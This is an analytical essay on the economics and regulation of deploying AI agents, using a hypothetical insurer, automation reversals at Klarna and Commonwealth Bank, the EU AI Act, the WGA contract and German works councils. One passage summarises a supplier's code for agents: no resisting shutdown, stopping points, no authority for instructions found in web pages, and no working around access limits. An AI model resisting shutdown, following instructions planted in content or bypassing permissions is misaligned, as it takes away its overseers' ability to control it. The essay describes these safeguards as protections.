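*Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 published sets of reusable instructions for web development, called Skills, with four models on 1,000 tasks. On average the instructions made results slightly worse and raised the amount of text the models processed by 72 to 394 per cent. They helped in only 17 to 36 per cent of the pairings of instructions and project, and which ones helped depended on the model. The study concludes that a set of instructions is not "a portable asset". The dependence on the model supports the worry about lock-in, but the poor results weaken it, because a firm loses little by abandoning instructions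 that weren't helping.

Suppose rebuilding the instructions, connections and tests for a new supplier would cost the insurer $400,000 and save $150,000 a year. The change would pay for itself after two years and eight months. If the insurer expects to replace the whole system in two years anyway, it should stay, and Liebowitz and Margolis would see nothing wrong with that. But if it has kept copies of its data and a few hundred old claims with known right answers, it can test a new model quickly. If that halves the cost, the change pays for itself in 16 months. Common technical standards also reduce the cost. In 2024 Anthropic published one for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol, and its main competitors have since adopted it.

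### Organisations that went back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, apologised, and let the staff stay in their jobs. It continued to pursue AI, and announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month.

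The Swedish payments company Klarna made a larger change and reversed less of it. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a person. It began with a small trial of remote workers on flexible hours. Klarna otherwise kept the change, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

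Going back can also be routine. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried an AI colonoscopy tool for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. McDonald's ended a test of AI order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs in 2024, when its restaurants still had crews who could take orders.

| Organisation | Time before the reversal | Who could still do the work | What prompted it |
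|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks | The same staff, still employed | Union, tribunal and rising calls |
| Klarna | Over a year | New recruits, after short training | Poor service |
| Stanford endoscopy unit | Three months | The same doctors | No measurable benefit |
| Finnish accounting firm | Seven years or more | The same accountants, out of practice | A wish for simpler computer systems |

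The accounting firm's case shows that people can relearn a complex task after years away from it, if they still work there and someone requires them to. The Commonwealth Bank's staff kept their jobs because their union had evidence about the phones and could take it to a tribunal. Klarna had dismissed few customer service agents of its own, because most worked for outside contractors. New recruits can also learn to answer payment questions much faster than insurance handlers can learn to judge injury claims.

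None of these organisations had let its experts go, waited years and then rebuilt the skill from nothing. That may be because few firms have used AI agents long enough to need to, or because failures stay private. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* notes that organisations are reluctant to let researchers see lost skills, and that its own case came to light by accident. The known reversals therefore show that going back is possible, but not how often firms want to and can't.

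### What a way back costs

The simplest precaution is to have people keep doing some of the work. Meng proposes regular tests of what staff can do without AI, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers maintaining competence as well as acquiring it. There is little evidence on how much practice is enough or what it costs, though the cost can be estimated.

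If our insurer receives 100,000 simple claims a year and handlers settle 5 per cent of them from start to finish, at an hour each, the work takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. At $50,000 a job, that would cost $150,000, or $1.50 for each claim received. Forty handlers would each settle about 125 claims a year. The insurer could also switch the agent off for a day every few months, which would have exposed the accountants' problem years earlier.

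In medicine, keeping doctors in practice without AI can mean worse care for some patients. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found an adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. A clinic that does one colonoscopy in ten without AI would therefore find adenomas in about 8 fewer of every 1,000 patients than if it always used AI. If the tool helps as little as it did at Stanford, working without it would do patients almost no harm, but the clinic would also have less reason to use it.

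A firm that delays job cuts until the agent has worked through a busy season pays a few months' extra wages. For the Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs, that would probably have cost less than a public dispute and an apology.

Training beginners is by far the most expensive precaution. If training takes six years, the insurer needs 60 trainees at a time to replace ten reviewers a year. At $40,000 each, they cost $2.4 million a year, and if the agent could do all their work, the insurer gets nothing for that money until they qualify. A rival that trained nobody can then hire them, so firms that act separately will tend to train too few people. An insurer acting alone can keep its current handlers in practice for much less than it would cost to keep training new ones.

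## Who else decides: suppliers, customers, staff and lawmakers?

Suppliers, customers, staff and lawmakers all impose limits on AI agents, some of them before an organisation's managers have discussed buying one. But an outside rule can also give a deployer more freedom, depending largely on whether its competitors have to follow the rule too. For example, an insurer that spends $2.4 million a year on training beginners may lose them to rivals that train nobody. If a law made every insurer train its share, the expense would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage.

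### What suppliers settle before the sale

Developers build much of an agent's behaviour into the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules, which customers can't change, from defaults, which they can. An insurer could, for example, tell a claims agent built on such a model to discuss only claims.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published as a draft in September 2026, has more to do with agents. The code ranks first, the organisation that deploys the model second and the person using it third, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Its main rules for agents are these:

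- The model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from auditors.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point. The model may not continue past it, or restart, without new permission.
- Web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority to give the model instructions unless someone grants it.
- If the model can finish a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task.
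- Any AI system to which it delegates work must keep to limits at least as strict, as Gibson (2026) notes in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*.

Suppose our insurer uses such a model to pay storm claims overnight, with a stopping point of 500 payments. If 800 claims arrive, 300 customers wait until a manager gives new permission in the morning. The insurer can agree a higher stopping point, but it can't remove it altogether. If the agent needs a medical report that it isn't allowed to open, it should leave the claim unfinished instead of finding another way in. These rules slow the insurer somewhat, but they protect its ability to stop the agent, which it needs if it ever wants to go back.

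Microsoft is not yet using its draft code of conduct to train its models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a revised version, due at the end of 2026, will guide models from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, and an insurer that buys software from Microsoft may be using another developer's model. Hennis advises deployers to treat the code as evidence of what the supplier intends, and to ask which model each feature uses.

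Models don't always follow their makers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published guidelines and found gaps of up to 20 per cent. The judges were also AI models, some made by the developers under test, so a deployer would still have to check the behaviour that matters to it.

Suppliers also choose the default settings, and many people never change them. In a study of an American company's pension plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that 86 per cent of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49 per cent of earlier recruits who had to sign up. A company's IT department probably pays more attention to settings than a new employee does to a pension form, but when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it increased what agents do without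 asking first at every customer that didn't change the setting.

Pricing can also influence how suppliers design agents. Intercom, which sells customer service software, launched its agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved, and charged nothing for those it passed to a person. Under this scheme, a handover costs the buyer only staff wages, but it earns Intercom nothing. Intercom therefore has a reason to design Fin to hand over fewer customers.

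Suppliers also decide when to withdraw a model. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers three months later. In its documentation that year, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a model. If the insurer needs three months to test a replacement on old claims and gets only 60 days' notice, it will still be testing when the old model is withdrawn.

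All of a supplier's customers face the same defaults, prices and retirement dates, so these rarely put one customer at a disadvantage to another. A rival that uses a different supplier avoids them, and the insurer can do the same if it's willing to pay the cost of switching.

### Staff and customers who decide first

Census Bureau economists found that employees often start using AI before their employer has chosen to. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Such bans don't reliably stop employees, because a company can't easily see what they do on their own phones. Managers who dislike AI may therefore have more control if they provide one approved tool with narrow permissions than if they provide none.

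Large customers can press a firm to use AI or to be careful with it. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the accounting firm KPMG had told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on the savings from AI or risk losing the work. The fee KPMG paid fell by about 14 per cent, from $416,000 to $357,000. An auditor in that position still chooses how to do the work, but has less money to pay people. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a reader found invented references in it. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used generative AI.

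A company that insures 5,000 vans could make its insurer promise that a person will make every decision to refuse a claim. A householder lacks that bargaining power and must switch insurers or rely on the law.

### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on organisations that use AI. Where the Act classes a system as high-risk, Article 26 requires the deployer to:

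- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the supplier if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

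The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people or to monitor their performance, and AI that sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't include home and car claims, so Article 26 probably wouldn't apply to our insurer's burst-pipe agent. If the same software also scored handlers by how often they overturned its drafts, that use would be high-risk. The handlers would then have a right to be told about the scoring, but customers whose claims the agent refused would gain nothing from Article 26.

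The oversight duty in Article 26 mentions competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per decision, so it may not prevent rubber-stamping. Whether it does depends on how regulators and courts interpret "support".

These duties don't apply until December 2027. The 16-month postponement left the requirements on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament. Rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI already apply, and have since 2 August 2026. Banks were glad of the extra time for their high-risk systems but still had to tell customers about chatbots from August, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

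A deployer can also take on a supplier's duties by accident. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that this happens when a deployer puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, an insurer would take on these duties if it used its claims assistant to choose which handlers to dismiss.

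Separate parts of the Act apply to companies that build general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google. These parts cover, for example, how developers document their models and test the most powerful ones for serious risks. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce them in August 2026. These rules may give the insurer a safer product, but they don't affect how many handlers it employs or what it lets the agent pay.

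### American rules on decisions about workers

Some American states regulate how employers use AI on their staff. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It has also barred uses that result in discrimination since then.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses above a certain size to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, and in some cases to let people opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A decision counts as human only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

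The rules therefore apply to employers whose managers simply sign what the software recommends, but not to those whose managers really decide. This gives employers a reason to have managers properly review the recommendations, which requiring a human signature alone doesn't. But neither state limits how many jobs an employer may automate.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that, under the contract the union won, a studio must tell a writer if any material it supplies came from AI and can't force a writer to use AI tools. A writer may choose to use them if the studio agrees. The guild also kept the right to challenge the use of writers' work to train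 AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

The most important term for pay is that AI output doesn't count as a writer's work. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor first draft, hire a writer to replace nearly all of it, and pay for a rewrite. Under the agreement, the AI draft can't reduce the writer's pay or credit. Studios can still use AI this way, but they gain much less from it.

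The 2026 agreement kept all of these protections and added one. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system that will produce outputs. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but it gained no right to refuse the licence and no guaranteed payment. The A.V. Club called the AI language "fairly light", and the guild's main concern in the talks was its health fund.

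The agreement runs until 1 May 2030, by which time the 2023 terms will have lasted more than six and a half years. Those terms did not protect the number of jobs. The guild says in its summary that a contraction in the industry has reduced employment and strained the health fund, though it doesn't blame AI. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that the actors' union also ratified a four-year contract, which its leaders say protects members against synthetic performers.

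These terms work partly because competing studios accept them together. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) covers the ABC, CBS and NBC networks and a long list of companies on whose behalf an alliance of producers signed. A studio that pays for a full script therefore doesn't lose business to another signatory that saves money by starting with an AI draft. It may still lose viewers to companies that never signed, such as foreign producers, or to YouTube creators, much as dockers lost packing work to inland warehouses.

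### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An AI agent that handles insurance claims normally records which employee approved what, and when, so a German insurer would usually need its works council's agreement before using one.

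If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council can delay an agent and negotiate its terms, but can't keep it out indefinitely. When a larger firm makes mass redundancies, the council also has a right to negotiate compensation, though it can't forbid the cuts. Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

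A January 2024 ruling by a Hamburg labour court shows how an employer can avoid this right. A company had let its staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own private accounts. The court held that the company didn't need the council's consent because it couldn't see what staff did there and so wasn't monitoring them. The arrangement gives staff more privacy from their employer, but it also reduces the council's say over the tool.

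There is little evidence on how works councils affect the use of AI agents. The nearest study, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019), covers digital technology more generally. In the 2016 survey it used, German workplaces with a council had somewhat less digital technology than those without. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, councils seemed to encourage it. This may be because councils resist technology that threatens jobs or privacy and welcome technology that reduces physical strain. But workplaces with councils also differ in other ways, and the survey predates modern AI agents.

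A works council's agreement binds only one employer, and rivals without a council face no such limits. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a council, though larger workplaces are more likely to have one. A council therefore influences the working terms of the employees it represents, but does little to reduce the competitive disadvantage those terms create for their employer.

### Why a rule for everyone costs each firm less

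Suppose that having a person properly decide every refused claim adds $20 to a $1,000 policy. An insurer that does this alone charges $1,020 while its rivals charge $1,000. If it loses a tenth of its customers each year and gains no new ones, it goes from 100,000 customers to about 59,000 in five years. If a law requires every insurer to do the same, they all charge about $1,020, so the extra $20 gives customers no reason to switch insurers, and insurers lose only the few people who decide to go without insurance.

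Customers now pay the $20. Those who would have preferred a cheaper policy and a faster answer from an agent lose that option. The law changes whether an insurer can afford to be careful, but lawmakers still have to judge whether that care is worth the money.

A law is also harder to break than a promise among rivals. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm gains by breaking such a promise. A regulator that can inspect and fine firms makes cheating less attractive.

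### Where shared rules fail

**Foreign competitors.** The AI Act covers a company outside the EU if people inside the EU receive or use what its AI produces, so an insurer can't escape the Act by processing European customers' applications abroad. But this protects European firms from less regulated rivals only within Europe. If a German carmaker and a Chinese one compete for buyers in Brazil, only the German company bears the cost of the Act's rules on using AI to manage its staff in Germany.

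Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from 13. Many of the others may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Outsiders therefore could not tell who was complying. A rule this weakly enforced gives a careful employer little assurance that its rivals bear the same cost.

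Competition law generally bars companies from agreeing to keep their costs or prices up, even for a good reason. Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors once agreed to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected because it estimated that the plan would cost €1.46 per kilo, while consumers valued the improvements at only 82 cents. An agreement among insurers to limit their use of AI agents could meet the same objection. American insurers have a partial exemption from federal competition law, but the courts interpret it narrowly, so insurers couldn't safely rely on it for an agreement about staffing.

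The chicken case also shows that firms can sometimes raise standards without an agreement. By 2020 the authority found that the chicken in Dutch supermarkets met higher standards than the abandoned plan had required. Under pressure from campaigners, the supermarkets had introduced better chicken one by one. Insurers might compete on careful claims handling too, if customers could see it as easily as they can read a label on a packet.

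Companies can, however, bargain jointly with a union, because American and European competition law both largely exempt genuine collective agreements on pay and working conditions. The studios could therefore accept limits on AI together through the writers' contract, whereas a private agreement among them to use less AI might have been illegal. Insurers rarely have this option because most claims handlers have no industry-wide union.

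Large firms might favour strict AI rules because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies and so keep new competitors out. The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system in certain high-risk categories (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). At the higher figure, one system costs an insurer with a million customers about 4 cents per customer, and an insurer with 20,000 customers about €2. Ten systems would cost the small insurer about €20 per customer, enough to affect its prices.

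The European banks, which are mostly large and established, instead welcomed the delay. That is only weak evidence against the theory, because a bank might dislike a rule's cost and still benefit from its effect on newcomers. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general, and that the 2026 changes mostly delayed its requirements. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the changes also simplified duties for smaller organisations. This reduces the advantage of size, but if a small insurer could skip a safeguard, it could undercut the larger ones that pay for it, and its customers would have less protection.
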